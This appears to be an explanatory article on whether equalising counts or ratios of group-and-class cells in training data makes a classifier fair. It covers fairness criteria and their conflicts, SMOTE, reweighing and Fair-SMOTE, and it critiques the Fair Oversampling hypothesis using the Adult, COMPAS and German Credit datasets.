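# Equalising counts or ratios of groups in training data, and when this makes a classifier fair

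## Groups, classes, base rates and what counts as fair

Balancing training data means changing how many examples of each kind a machine-learning system learns from, or how heavily each kind counts. The examples are often records of people, each with a known outcome, such as whether the person repaid a loan. A learning algorithm uses these records to fit a rule that predicts the outcome for new people. Some kinds of people are scarce in the records, so developers duplicate, synthesise, delete or reweight examples, hoping to spread the rule's mistakes more evenly across men and women, or across racial groups. They can aim for equal numbers or for equal proportions, and a dataset can have one without the other. Dablain, Krawczyk and Chawla (2022), in *Towards A Holistic View of Bias in Machine Learning*, proposed that equal numbers can be enough even where proportions still differ between groups.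 Testing that proposal requires choosing a definition of "fair", because the common definitions conflict when groups differ in how often the outcome occurs.

### Cells and base rates in the Adult data

A binary classifier is a rule that takes what is known about a person (the features) and guesses which of two outcomes applies to them. One outcome is called the positive class and the other the negative class. The positive class can be a good outcome, such as repaying a loan, or a bad one, such as committing another crime.

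A protected group is a set of people who share a characteristic that has served as a basis for discrimination. *Classification*, a textbook chapter on fairness in machine learning, lists race, sex, religion, disability status and place of birth among the categories that United States law recognises. Deleting the sex or race column seldom stops a classifier from using that information, because many features that each correlate weakly with the group can together reveal it.

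The standard practice dataset in this field is UCI's *Adult*, a set of 48,842 records from 1994 in a repository at the University of California, Irvine. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. High income is the positive class, and sex is the protected characteristic in the counts that Dablain and colleagues give:

| | Low income | High income | Total | Base rate |
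|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 22,732 | 9,918 | 32,650 | 30.4% |
| Women | 14,423 | 1,769 | 16,192 | 10.9% |
| Both | 37,155 | 11,687 | 48,842 | 23.9% |

A cell is all the training examples that share one protected group and one class. The Adult dataset, split by sex and income, has four cells, and the smallest, high-earning women, holds under 4% of the data. The base rate is the share of a group that belongs to the positive class. Group size and base rate can vary separately. In Adult, men outnumber women 2 to 1 overall but 5.6 to 1 among high earners. Deleting half the men at random would make the two groups about equal in size but leave both base rates nearly unchanged.

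The gap between 30.4% and 10.9% is partly due to the choice of income cutoff. Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Retiring Adult*, traced the records to the US Census Bureau's Current Population Survey and found that $50,000 was the 76th percentile of individual income in 1994 but the 89th percentile among women. They rebuilt the dataset with cutoffs from $6,000 to $70,000. Accuracy, the size of the fairness violations and the effect of standard remedies all changed substantially with the cutoff. More than 300 papers on fairness had used Adult by then, nearly always at $50,000, so their results mostly apply to one rather extreme version of the task.

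### Error rates

Y is a person's true class (1 for positive, 0 for negative), Ŷ is the classifier's guess and A is the person's group. P(S | T) is the share of people meeting condition T who also meet condition S.

- True positive rate: TPR = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1). This is the share of actual positives whom the classifier labels positive; the remainder, 1 − TPR, is the false negative rate.
- False positive rate: FPR = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0). This is the share of actual negatives whom the classifier wrongly labels positive.
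- Balanced accuracy: ½ (TPR + 1 − FPR). This is the mean of the share of positives and the share of negatives that the classifier gets right.

Accuracy, the share of all guesses that are right, is a poor guide when classes are unequal in size. In Adult, a classifier that guesses low income for everybody is right for 76.1% of people and 89.1% of women, but its balanced accuracy is 0.5, the same as random guessing. This explains why a standard logistic regression in Ding and colleagues reached 85% accuracy overall and 92.7% on women. The model improved on the constant guess by about 9 percentage points overall and by under 4 among women, so its higher accuracy on women doesn't show that it served them better.

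### Five criteria

Let a and b be two groups. Some criteria apply to the guess Ŷ and others to a score S between 0 and 1, which a decision-maker usually turns into a guess by picking a cutoff.

- Demographic parity: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b). The classifier labels the same share of each group positive.
- Equal opportunity: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b). The groups have the same true positive rate.
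- Equalised odds: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b) for both y = 1 and y = 0. The groups have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate.
- Predictive parity: P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = b). A positive label is correct equally often in each group; the name for that share is precision.
- Calibration within groups: P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = s for every score s and every group a. Among members of a group who receive a score of s, a share s is in fact positive.

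In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed equalised odds and equal opportunity as replacements for demographic parity, repeating two earlier objections to it. First, demographic parity lets a lender accept qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, as long as the percentages match. They noted that this can happen unintentionally when one group has little or no training data. Second, demographic parity rules out a perfect classifier whenever base rates differ. On the Adult dataset, a perfect classifier would label 30.4% of men and 10.9% of women as high earners, failing demographic parity by almost 20 percentage points. It would still satisfy equalised odds, because both groups would have a true positive rate of 1 and a false positive rate of 0.

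### Average odds difference

Equalised odds involves two gaps, and many experiments report a single number in their place. The average odds difference is

AOD = ½ [(TPR of a − TPR of b) + (FPR of a − FPR of b)].

The average odds difference is the mean of the signed differences in true and false positive rates between groups, so the two differences can cancel. Suppose group a has a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.1, while group b has 0.7 and 0.3. The differences are +0.2 and −0.2, and their average is zero. Yet the classifier is worse for group b in both respects, since it misses 30% of the positives in group b against 10% in group a, and wrongly flags 30% of the negatives against 10%.

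Yu, Chakraborty and Menzies (2021) explain in *FairBalance* that an average odds difference of zero means only that TPR + FPR is the same in both groups, so the classifier does not assign positive labels more readily in one group than in the other. How well it separates positives from negatives depends on TPR − FPR, which balanced accuracy includes but the average odds difference does not. In the example, the two groups have balanced accuracies of 0.9 and 0.7. If the average odds difference is zero and the groups also have equal balanced accuracy, the gaps in TPR and FPR must both be zero, so equalised odds holds.

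A simple fix is to average the absolute gaps, which gives 0.2 in the example. The choice also matters on real data. For a support vector machine (a standard type of classifier) trained on a resampled version of Adult, Dablain and colleagues report small values for both versions, but the absolute one (0.042) is twice the signed one (0.021).

### Why the criteria conflict when base rates differ

The conflict became a public dispute in 2016 over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores US criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled high-risk. Northpointe, the developer, replied that high-risk labels were correct about equally often for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) used simple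 arithmetic to show why both claims were correct.

Take a group of N people with base rate p. The classifier produces pN × TPR true positives and (1 − p)N × FPR false positives. Precision, or PPV, is the true positives' share of the two together, so there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for each true positive. Put these together and solve for the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

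If two groups have the same precision and true positive rate but different base rates p, their false positive rates must differ. The only exceptions are the degenerate cases where the classifier's positive predictions are never wrong or it finds no positives.

With Adult's base rates, p/(1 − p) is 0.436 for men and 0.123 for women. If precision is 0.7 and the true positive rate is 0.6 in both groups, the false positive rate is 0.436 × (0.3/0.7) × 0.6 = 11.2% for men and 3.2% for women. The ratio, about 3.6, is the same for any precision and true positive rate that the groups share. In the COMPAS data that Chouldechova analysed, 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so the same calculation gives a ratio of about 1.6.

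The identity also shows that equalised odds can produce unequal precision. Take a classifier on Adult with a true positive rate of 0.6 and a false positive rate of 0.1 for both men and women. Of 1,000 men, it flags about 182 high earners and 70 others, for a precision of 72%. Of 1,000 women, it flags about 66 high earners and 89 others, for a precision of 42%. Precision is lower for women because the group has fewer high earners to find and more low earners to flag by mistake, not because their records were treated differently.

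Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved the counterpart for scores. Instead of equal error rates, they required actual positives to receive the same average score in both groups, and actual negatives to do so too. These two conditions and calibration within groups can all hold only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. This is because calibration makes the scores in a group add up to the number of positives in it. If p is the group's base rate, x the average score of its negatives and y the average score of its positives, then (1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y). On Adult this is x = 0.436(1 − y) for men and x = 0.123(1 − y) for women, and the only pair of values that solves both is y = 1 and x = 0, a perfect score. If high earners of both sexes average 0.6, for example,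 low-earning men must average 0.17 and low-earning women 0.05. The paper also shows that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

Calibration and equal error rates conflict when both apply to the same output, so the common summary that they "are incompatible" is slightly too strong. Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, applied calibration to the score and equal error rates to the yes-or-no decision that a single cutoff produces, and found that the two can coexist. For example, the equalised-odds classifier above can be turned into a score by assigning 0.72 to each flagged man and 0.16 to each unflagged man, the actual shares of high earners among them, and 0.42 and 0.05 to women on the same basis. These scores are calibrated within groups by construction. A cutoff of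 0.4 for everyone reproduces the original decisions, whose error rates are equal, but a cutoff of 0.5 would flag no women. In general, the share of positives in each group must be at or above the cutoff among flagged people (the group's precision) and below it among unflagged people. More informative features make this easier. Precision still differs between the groups, so predictive parity fails even though the score is calibrated.

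Demographic parity conflicts with equalised odds for a similar reason. In a group with base rate p, a classifier labels a share p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR positive. Equalised odds requires the same TPR and FPR in both groups, so their shares differ by the gap in base rates times (TPR − FPR). This difference is zero only when the base rates match or when the classifier's guess carries no information about the outcome. Bargh (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, therefore recommends checking base rates before enforcing demographic parity. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, combine all these results in one theorem about scores. When base rates differ, an informative but imperfect score can satisfy at most one of three conditions: the same distribution of scores in each group, the same distribution across groups within each class,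 and the same meaning of a given score in each group.

### The meaning of "fair" from here on

No classifier of practical interest can satisfy every fairness criterion, so someone has to choose among them, and the right choice depends on how the classifier is used. For example, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), equal false negative rates may matter most for a screening test that leads to further checks, equal false positive rates for a decision to detain someone, and calibration for a score that a physician compares with a single threshold.

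From here on, "fair" means approximately equalised odds, with small gaps between groups in both the true positive rate and the false positive rate, unless a sentence names another criterion. Equalised odds covers both kinds of error, and a perfect classifier always satisfies it. Most experiments on balancing measure something close to it, although some report only the signed average odds difference, in which gaps of opposite sign can cancel out. Calibration needs separate attention because balancing the training data usually disturbs it.

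*A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2022) points out that when base rates differ, the most accurate classifier available may violate equalised odds. Enforcing equalised odds then increases the total number of errors. The criterion also assumes that the recorded outcomes are correct. The paper describes a hospital that selects patients for a specialised treatment and, because it lacks data on medical need, trains its model on past healthcare costs. If a minority group has had less access to care, its members will have lower costs than equally ill patients from other groups. The hospital could then equalise both error rates exactly, as measured against cost, and still select minority patients only when they were sicker than the others it selected.

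## Five things that balancing can make equal

A training set with two groups and two classes has four cell counts, and calling it "balanced" could mean at least five different things. The groups here are a and b, and n(g, y) is the number of training examples in group g with class y, where y is 1 for positive and 0 for negative.

- Class-total balance: n(a,1) + n(b,1) = n(a,0) + n(b,0). The classes have equal numbers overall, whatever happens inside the groups.
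- Group-total balance: n(a,1) + n(a,0) = n(b,1) + n(b,0). The groups have equal numbers overall, whatever their classes.
- Ratio balance: n(a,1)/n(a,0) = n(b,1)/n(b,0). Both groups have the same ratio of positives to negatives, whatever that ratio is.
- Within-group class balance: n(a,1) = n(a,0) and n(b,1) = n(b,0). Each group has as many positives as negatives, but the groups may differ in size.
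- Full count balance: n(a,1) = n(a,0) = n(b,1) = n(b,0). All four cells have the same number of examples.

Many sets of counts satisfy each definition, so the table below shows one way to apply each to Adult. For class-total balance, high earners are copied at random until there are as many of them as low earners. For group-total balance, women are copied at random until there are as many of them as men. The row for ratio balance keeps the original totals of men, women, high earners and low earners, and changes only how many people of each sex are in each income class. For within-group class balance, the number of high earners of each sex is raised to match the number of low earners of that sex. For full count balance, every cell is raised to the size of the largest.

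| | Men, low income | Men, high income | Women, low income | Women, high income | Base rate, men | Base rate, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 22,732 | 9,918 | 14,423 | 1,769 | 30.4% | 10.9% |
| Class-total balance | 22,732 | 31,531 | 14,423 | 5,624 | 58.1% | 28.1% |
| Group-total balance | 22,732 | 9,918 | 29,083 | 3,567 | 30.4% | 10.9% |
| Ratio balance | 24,837 | 7,813 | 12,318 | 3,874 | 23.9% | 23.9% |
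| Within-group class balance | 22,732 | 22,732 | 14,423 | 14,423 | 50% | 50% |
| Full count balance | 22,732 | 22,732 | 22,732 | 22,732 | 50% | 50% |

Equalising the class totals widened the gap in base rates from 19 percentage points to 30. Copying high earners at random multiplies their number by 3.18 in both sexes, so it multiplies each sex's ratio of high to low earners by the same factor. The men's ratio was 3.56 times the women's before the copying and still is afterwards. Copying or deleting at random within a class can therefore never create ratio balance. Copying women at random can't create it either, because that doesn't change the women's ratio.

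### Which kinds of balance imply which

Full count balance implies the other four. If every cell holds k examples, each class and each group has 2k examples in total. Each group has k positives and k negatives, so its ratio of positives to negatives is 1.

Within-group class balance implies ratio balance, since the ratio is then 1 in both groups. It also implies class-total balance, because adding its two equations gives equal class totals. It doesn't imply group-total balance. For example, the Adult row has 45,464 men and 28,846 women.

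Class-total balance and group-total balance together do not imply ratio balance. Suppose group a has 40 positives and 10 negatives, while group b has 10 positives and 40 negatives. Each class has 50 examples and so does each group, but the ratio of positives to negatives is 4 in group a and ¼ in group b. More generally, in any set of 100 examples with equal class totals and equal group totals, if n(a,1) = k, then n(a,0) and n(b,1) are both 50 − k and n(b,0) is k. Since k can be any whole number from 0 to 50, the base rates can be identical (k = 25), or 100% in one group and 0% in the other (k = 0 or 50).

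Class-total balance and ratio balance together are equivalent to within-group class balance. If both groups have the same ratio r of positives to negatives, the whole dataset has that ratio too, so r must be 1 when the class totals are equal. Adding group-total balance makes all four cells equal.

This leaves three basic conditions: equal class totals, equal group totals and equal ratios. Any two can hold without the third. The 40-and-10 example lacks only equal ratios, the within-group row for Adult lacks only equal group totals, and a set with 10 positives and 40 negatives in each group lacks only equal class totals.

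### Why "counts or ratios" is an incomplete question

"Equal counts" can mean equal class totals, equal group totals, equal classes inside each group, or equal counts in all four cells. Groups can still have very different base rates when the class totals or group totals are equal. The other two kinds of balancing give every group the same base rate, so they equalise the ratios too. Dablain and colleagues describe their method, Fair Oversampling, as balancing numbers and not ratios, but it raises each group's smaller class to match its larger one, which gives both groups a class ratio of 1. The ratio of men to women remains unequal, and on Adult it becomes 1.58 to 1 in both classes.

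"Equal ratios" can mean that the ratios match or that they all equal 1, and the difference matters a lot. For matching ratios, comparing positives to negatives across groups is equivalent to comparing men to women across classes, since both reduce to n(a,1) × n(b,0) = n(a,0) × n(b,1). Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, point out that equalising only the classes, or only the groups, does not make group and class statistically independent. Their "joint balancing" does, by multiplying the frequency of each kind of example by P(Y)P(Z)/P(Y,Z), where Y is the class and Z the group. This is ratio balance with the original class and group totals unchanged.

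They then list matching the numbers in all the cells as one way to carry it out, which is correct only if the classes and the groups were already equal in size. On the Adult dataset, the formula leaves 23.9% of each sex in the high-income class, while matching the cells gives 50%. Both methods make income independent of sex, but high earners are about twice as common in the training data when the cells are matched.

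### SMOTE

The best-known method for evening out class totals is SMOTE, the Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique. Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues (2011), in *SMOTE*, a paper that first appeared in 2002, proposed making new examples of the smaller class instead of copying existing ones. Take an example x from the smaller class, find its five nearest neighbours within that class, pick one of them (x′) at random, and compute

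new example = x + λ(x′ − x), where λ is a random number between 0 and 1.

The new example lies on the line between two real ones. If x is (6, 4), x′ is (4, 3) and λ is 0.5, the new example is (5, 3.5). The user decides how many new examples to make. Equalising the class totals on Adult would take 25,468 new high earners, or about 2.2 for each real one.

SMOTE treats sex, if the data include it, like any other feature. Two categories have no midpoint, so the version for mixed data gives each new example the value that most of the neighbours have. High-earning men outnumber high-earning women 5.6 to 1, so an example that starts from a woman can easily come out as a man. SMOTE could therefore leave even fewer high-earning women than the 5,624 that random copying produces.

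Chakraborty, Majumder and Menzies (2021), in *Bias in Machine Learning Software*, equalised class totals on the Adult dataset in four ways: random copying, random deletion, SMOTE and a variant of SMOTE. With logistic regression, the gap in true positive rate between the sexes was 0.24 on the original data and 0.34 to 0.37 after balancing. They concluded that ordinary class balancing damages fairness. The gap in true positive rate supports this, but the average odds difference rose only under plain SMOTE and fell under the other three methods.

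### Reweighing

Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, wanted group and class to be independent in the training data without changing anybody's label or the overall share of positives. They called their solution reweighing. It is one particular choice of weights within the general technique of reweighting, which multiplies each example's loss by a weight. Let n(g) be the size of group g, n(y) the size of class y and N the size of the whole dataset. The weight for each example in a cell is

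W(g, y) = n(g) × n(y) / (N × n(g, y)).

If group and class were independent, a cell would hold n(g) × n(y)/N examples. The weight is this expected count divided by the actual count.

On Adult, the expected number of high-income women is 16,192 × 11,687/48,842, or 3,874. The actual number is 1,769, so each gets a weight of 2.19. The expected number of high-income men is 7,813 and the actual number is 9,918, so each gets a weight of 0.79. Low-income women get a weight of 0.85 and low-income men 1.09. Multiplying the original counts by these weights gives the ratio-balance row of the table, with 23.9% positive in both groups. The weighted data still has two men for every woman and 3.2 low earners for every high earner, so reweighing achieves ratio balance but neither class-total nor group-total balance.

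The same weights can have a different result on other data. Kamiran and Calders illustrate their method with 40 points: 8 positives and 12 negatives in the disadvantaged group, and 12 positives and 8 negatives in the other. The target is 10 points in every cell, which is full count balance, but only because each class and each group already had 20 points.

Kamiran and Calders judged classifiers by their gap in demographic parity, so they did not design reweighing for equalised odds. The FairBalance weights, which Yu and colleagues designed for equalised odds, balance the classes within each group and keep the groups' relative sizes.

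### Fair-SMOTE

Chakraborty and colleagues proposed Fair-SMOTE to get full count balance. It divides the training data into the four cells and adds synthetic examples to the three smaller ones until they match the largest. Each new example combines values from a randomly chosen record and its two nearest neighbours in the same cell, so synthetic high-earning women are made only from the records of real high-earning women. On the whole Adult dataset, Fair-SMOTE would add 8,309 low-earning women, 12,814 high-earning men and 20,963 high-earning women, or about 12 synthetic high-earning women for each real one.

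A second step removes every example whose predicted label changes when the recorded sex is flipped. The predictions come from a logistic regression trained on the enlarged data. Chakraborty and colleagues regard the removed examples as having biased labels, and found that 11% of Adult's rows fail the test for sex and 3% for race. This reading seems too strong, because the test compares two predictions without checking the label, so a row with a correct label can fail it.

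The deletion also comes after the balancing, and no later step restores the equal counts, so the final training set may not have exactly equal cells. Yu and colleagues treat the deletion as a separate method, and in their comparisons "Fair-SMOTE" means only the balancing step.

### Four routes to the same weighted table

Duplicating, synthesising, discarding and reweighting can all lead to the same weighted table, but they differ in how many distinct examples the learner gets. For full count balance on Adult, the routes compare as follows, with weights scaled to average 1:

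| Route | Rows in the training set | Real records used | High-earning women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discarding | 7,076 | 7,076 | 1,769 real, once each |
| Duplicating | 90,928 | 48,842 | 1,769 real, about 13 times each |
| Synthesising | 90,928 | 48,842 | 1,769 real plus 20,963 synthetic |
| Reweighting | 48,842 | 48,842 | 1,769 real, with a weight of 6.9 each |

No route adds a single real high-earning woman.

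Duplicating records and reweighting them are nearly the same operation. For a learner that minimises a sum of losses, including a record k times has the same effect as giving it a weight of k, because both multiply its loss by k. The two can differ for learners that rely on raw counts, such as a decision tree with a minimum number of examples per leaf.

Discarding removes 86% of the records in Adult. Compared with reweighting, it reduces precision by less than that percentage, because unequal weights also waste some information. If the loss has the same variance in every cell, an average over records with weights w is as precise as a plain average over (Σw)²/Σw² records. That is about 20,500 records for the reweighted data, against 7,076 after discarding. In large neural networks, weighting and discarding can differ in ways that this calculation doesn't capture.

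Random resampling can lose records even from a cell that it enlarges. For learners that don't accept weights, Kamiran and Calders suggest drawing examples from each cell with replacement until it reaches its expected size. On the Adult dataset, that means 3,874 draws from the 1,769 high-earning women, and about 11% of these women would never be drawn. Across all four cells, the resampled data would contain only about 30,400 of the 48,842 records, although its cell counts would match those of the reweighted data. Copying every record a fixed number of times, and drawing at random only for the remainder, avoids most of this loss in the enlarged cells.

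The balancing method can also change the final counts when the target doesn't fully determine them. Balancing the classes within each group, for example, doesn't fix the relative size of the groups. On Adult, adding high earners of each sex leaves 1.6 men per woman, and weights that preserve group sizes leave 2.0. Discarding low earners leaves 5.6, because only 1,769 women and 9,918 men remain in each class.

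Only synthesising gives the learner new points, and whether they help has to be tested. Chawla and colleagues argued that copies make a decision tree draw small, specific regions around the repeated examples, while interpolated examples make it draw broader ones. On a mammography dataset with 260 positives and 10,923 negatives, heavy copying produced much larger trees than interpolating with SMOTE and recognised fewer of the positives. On the Adult dataset, however, SMOTE did no better than discarding low earners. Chawla and colleagues suspected that high earners' numeric features vary so much that the interpolated examples land among the low earners.

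Interpolation also distorts the cell it enlarges. If x′ were a random member of the cell, the new examples would have the cell's average but only two-thirds of its variance, because λ² and (1 − λ)² each average one-third. Choosing a close neighbour as x′ reduces this loss of variance but makes the new example more like a copy. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that SMOTE with its default setting tends towards copying the original examples as the data grow.

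Their review also covers a benchmark of 104 datasets in which SMOTE beat doing nothing. With a support vector machine, it raised the chance that a random positive scores above a random negative from 0.857 to 0.900, but the benchmark did not include class weights. Intharah and colleagues did compare SMOTE with class weights, using random forests and gradient boosting (two strong learners built from many decision trees), and found no difference on any of four measures of overall performance. This is decent evidence that synthetic examples add little beyond the extra weight they give a class, though it concerns class totals and not gaps between groups. Synthesising examples is also slow. In Yu and colleagues' experiments on the Adult dataset, Fair-SMOTE took 143 seconds and reweighing took 1.2.

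Duplicating or synthesising examples before splitting the data into training and test sets can also inflate the classifier's scores, because copies or near-copies of test examples end up in the training set. Intharah and colleagues estimate that 37% of published applications of SMOTE make this mistake. They also describe an investigation of more than 20 studies that reported near-perfect results in predicting preterm birth. Those results fell sharply when the investigators split the data first.

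## The hypothesis that equal numbers suffice

Dablain and colleagues proposed the hypothesis in a 2022 preprint to explain the results of their own method, Fair Oversampling. The method uses synthetic examples to equalise the classes within each group. Classifiers trained on its output had similar error rates for men and women. They attributed this to the equal numbers of examples and argued that the groups' ratios did not need balancing. A revised version, published in *Discover Data* in 2024, has the same method and the same results for it but a different explanation.

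### The argument and its gaps

The hypothesis is about parametric models, which have a fixed set of adjustable numbers (parameters, or weights) that training tunes. Logistic regression is a simple example. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. Dablain and colleagues wrote that equal numbers of examples help such models "balance gradients and model weights", where a gradient is the direction and size of the adjustment that the training data call for. They gave the argument only a paragraph. Written out in full, it has three premises and a conclusion:

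1. Each cell pulls on the model's parameters in proportion to its number of examples.
2. If the numbers are equal, the pulls offset each other and the parameters favour neither side.
3. Parameters that favour neither side give the groups similar error rates.
4. Therefore, the groups' ratios can stay unequal as long as the numbers are equal.

The premise that a cell's pull on the model is proportional to its number of examples is roughly right for any learner that minimises a sum of losses, because every example adds one term to the sum. But the pull also depends on how badly the model currently predicts the cell's examples.

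The sides in "neither side" could be the two classes or the two groups. Dablain and colleagues write of equal numbers of both, but their method equalises only the classes within each group. On Adult, its output still has 1.58 men for every woman. If pull is proportional to numbers, men's examples still pull harder on the parameters than women's, so equal pull from the two sexes can't be the reason for equal error rates. At most, the examples of high earners and low earners of the same sex offset each other.

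The step from parameters to error rates is the weakest in the argument. All groups share one set of parameters, but each group has its own error rates, which depend on where its members fall relative to the classifier's cutoff. If high-earning women resemble low earners more closely than high-earning men do, the classifier can miss a larger share of the women, no matter how many copies of them the training data contain.

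The conclusion holds, at best, for the ratio of men to women, because Fair Oversampling does equalise the class ratios. The preprint is also inconsistent about ratios. Its list of contributions attributes the fairer results to "proportionately balanced" training sets, which sounds like the opposite of balancing numbers but not ratios.

### Fair Oversampling on Adult

Fair Oversampling has five steps:

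1. Find the smaller class in the dataset as a whole. On Adult, this is the high earners.
2. Calculate each group's shortfall, which is its number of larger-class members minus its number of smaller-class members. For men, this is 22,732 − 9,918 = 12,814. For women, it is 14,423 − 1,769 = 12,654.
3. Start with the group that has the smaller shortfall, which on Adult is women. Create 12,654 new high-earning women by SMOTE's interpolation, looking for neighbours only among the high-earning women.
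4. Create 12,814 high-earning men in the same way, but look for neighbours among all high earners, women included.
5. Add the synthetic examples to the original data and train the classifier on the result.

This gives 22,732 men and 14,423 women in each income class. About a third of the 74,310 records are synthetic. This is within-group class balance, so the base rate is now 50% for both sexes and only the ratio of men to women remains unequal. Because the method equalises the groups' class ratios, its success can't show that equal numbers are enough when those ratios differ.

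The same is true of the other two datasets in the experiments. German Credit covers 1,000 loan applicants, and its smaller class is people with bad credit. COMPAS covers 7,214 defendants, and its smaller class is people who reoffended within two years. In all three datasets, the protected groups are men and women.

| | Adult | COMPAS | German Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of men in the smaller class | 30.4% | 47.3% | 27.7% |
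| Share of women in the smaller class | 10.9% | 35.7% | 35.2% |
| Synthetic men added | 12,814 | 313 | 308 |
| Synthetic women added | 12,654 | 399 | 92 |
| Share of each sex in that class afterwards | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Men per woman afterwards | 1.58 | 3.42 | 2.48 |

On the Adult dataset, plain SMOTE and Fair Oversampling both add 25,468 high earners. If SMOTE kept the original mix of the sexes, about 21,600 of those it added would be men and 3,900 would be women, so the main difference between the two methods is how many of the new high earners are women.

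### Neighbours from the other group

Looking for a man's neighbours among all high earners can create examples that are partly male and partly female. Suppose a high-earning man is 50 and works 45 hours a week, and his neighbour is a high-earning woman who is 46 and works 41. Code men as 1 and women as 0, and let the random number be 0.25. If the interpolation includes sex, the synthetic example is 49 years old, works 44 hours and has a sex of 0.75. Fair Oversampling counts this example as a man. Dablain and colleagues call this effect blurring and report that it reduced bias, but none of the preprint's four experiments compares the method with and without blurring.

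In the preprint by Dablain and colleagues, the text and the pseudocode differ on whether the method blurs the groups at all. In the text, the second group's neighbours come from the whole smaller class. In the pseudocode, they come only from the group's own cell, so the method never mixes men and women.

The pseudocode also creates each new example as B + R × (B − N), where B is the chosen record, N its neighbour and R a random number between 0 and 1. SMOTE uses N − B instead. The printed formula puts the new example on the opposite side of B from N. For the man above, it would produce an example aged 51 with a sex of 1.25, which exaggerates the difference between the sexes. This is probably a misprint, but it makes the pseudocode an unreliable description of the experiments.

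Even under the text's version, the amount of blurring is uncertain. Women are 15% of the real high earners, so about 15% of the men's neighbours would be women if the distances didn't depend on sex or anything related to it. The share would be lower if men mostly resemble other men. It could be much higher if the search also includes the synthetic women from the earlier step, because women would then make up 59% of the high earners.

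Only the group with the larger shortfall gets neighbours from outside its own cell. That group is men on Adult and German Credit, and women on COMPAS. On Adult, the two shortfalls differ by just 160 people, so a slightly different sample could make it women instead. The hypothesis that equal numbers suffice doesn't explain why the groups should be treated differently in this way.

### Results on three datasets

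Dablain and colleagues trained a support vector machine and a logistic regression on each dataset and used five-fold cross-validation. That means dividing the data into five parts, training on four, testing on the fifth and averaging over the five possible choices of test part. The table shows the average odds difference, with balanced accuracy in brackets:

| | Untreated | SMOTE | Reweighing | Fair Oversampling |
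|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, support vector machine | 0.189 (0.705) | 0.309 (0.804) | 0.063 (0.767) | 0.021 (0.794) |
| Adult, logistic regression | 0.196 (0.677) | 0.324 (0.760) | 0.008 (0.694) | 0.014 (0.735) |
| COMPAS, support vector machine | 0.202 (0.664) | 0.218 (0.670) | 0.032 (0.645) | 0.013 (0.668) |
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 0.213 (0.665) | 0.227 (0.673) | 0.017 (0.667) | 0.014 (0.667) |
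| German Credit, support vector machine | 0.105 (0.649) | 0.050 (0.706) | 0.041 (0.688) | 0.017 (0.700) |
| German Credit, logistic regression | 0.089 (0.647) | 0.066 (0.716) | 0.068 (0.610) | 0.045 (0.714) |

Fair Oversampling has the smallest average odds difference in five of the six rows, and higher balanced accuracy than no treatment in all six. These are good results for such a simple method. In the remaining row, logistic regression on Adult, reweighing has a slightly smaller difference (0.008 against 0.014) but lower balanced accuracy (0.694 against 0.735). Its advantage in fairness is too small to mean much, because with 1,769 high-earning women and a true positive rate of about 0.7, the sampling error in the women's rate alone is about 1 percentage point. On German Credit, which has 109 women with bad credit, the sampling error calculated the same way is over 4 points, so the ranking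 of methods there deserves little weight.

The signed average also makes Fair Oversampling look somewhat better than it should. For the support vector machine on Adult, Fair Oversampling leaves a gap between the sexes of 0.060 in the true positive rate and 0.025 in the false positive rate, while reweighing leaves gaps of 0.010 and 0.117. Fair Oversampling is better on the average of the two, but someone who mainly wants to find high earners of both sexes equally often would prefer reweighing.

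The Adult rows help test the hypothesis because the four treatments cover every combination of two properties, equal class totals and equal class ratios across the sexes. The untreated data have neither, SMOTE equalises the totals, reweighing equalises the ratios, and Fair Oversampling does both. The average odds difference fell sharply whenever the ratios were equal and rose when only the totals were. COMPAS has the same pattern, which suggests that the ratios matter more than the numbers, although the comparison is confounded because reweighing uses only real records while the two oversampling methods add synthetic ones.

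SMOTE's poor results on Adult and COMPAS may not apply to other kinds of data. Intharah and colleagues searched the medical literature for comparative studies of oversampling and fairness. All but one reported smaller disparities after oversampling, and the exception had mixed results, but Intharah and colleagues consider the question unsettled. The average odds difference also fell after SMOTE on German Credit, where the shares of men and women in the smaller class are closer together than in Adult or COMPAS.

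The preprint also combined Fair Oversampling with three learning algorithms designed to increase fairness during training. The average odds difference fell in seven of the nine combinations of algorithm and dataset. One algorithm, exponentiated gradient reduction, trains a series of weighted classifiers and mixes them so that the result meets a fairness constraint. On Adult, adding Fair Oversampling raised this algorithm's balanced accuracy from 0.668 to 0.739 and barely changed its average odds difference, which went from 0.009 to 0.011. More equal classes can therefore still improve balanced accuracy when another method already addresses fairness.

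### Weaker fairness at stronger imbalance

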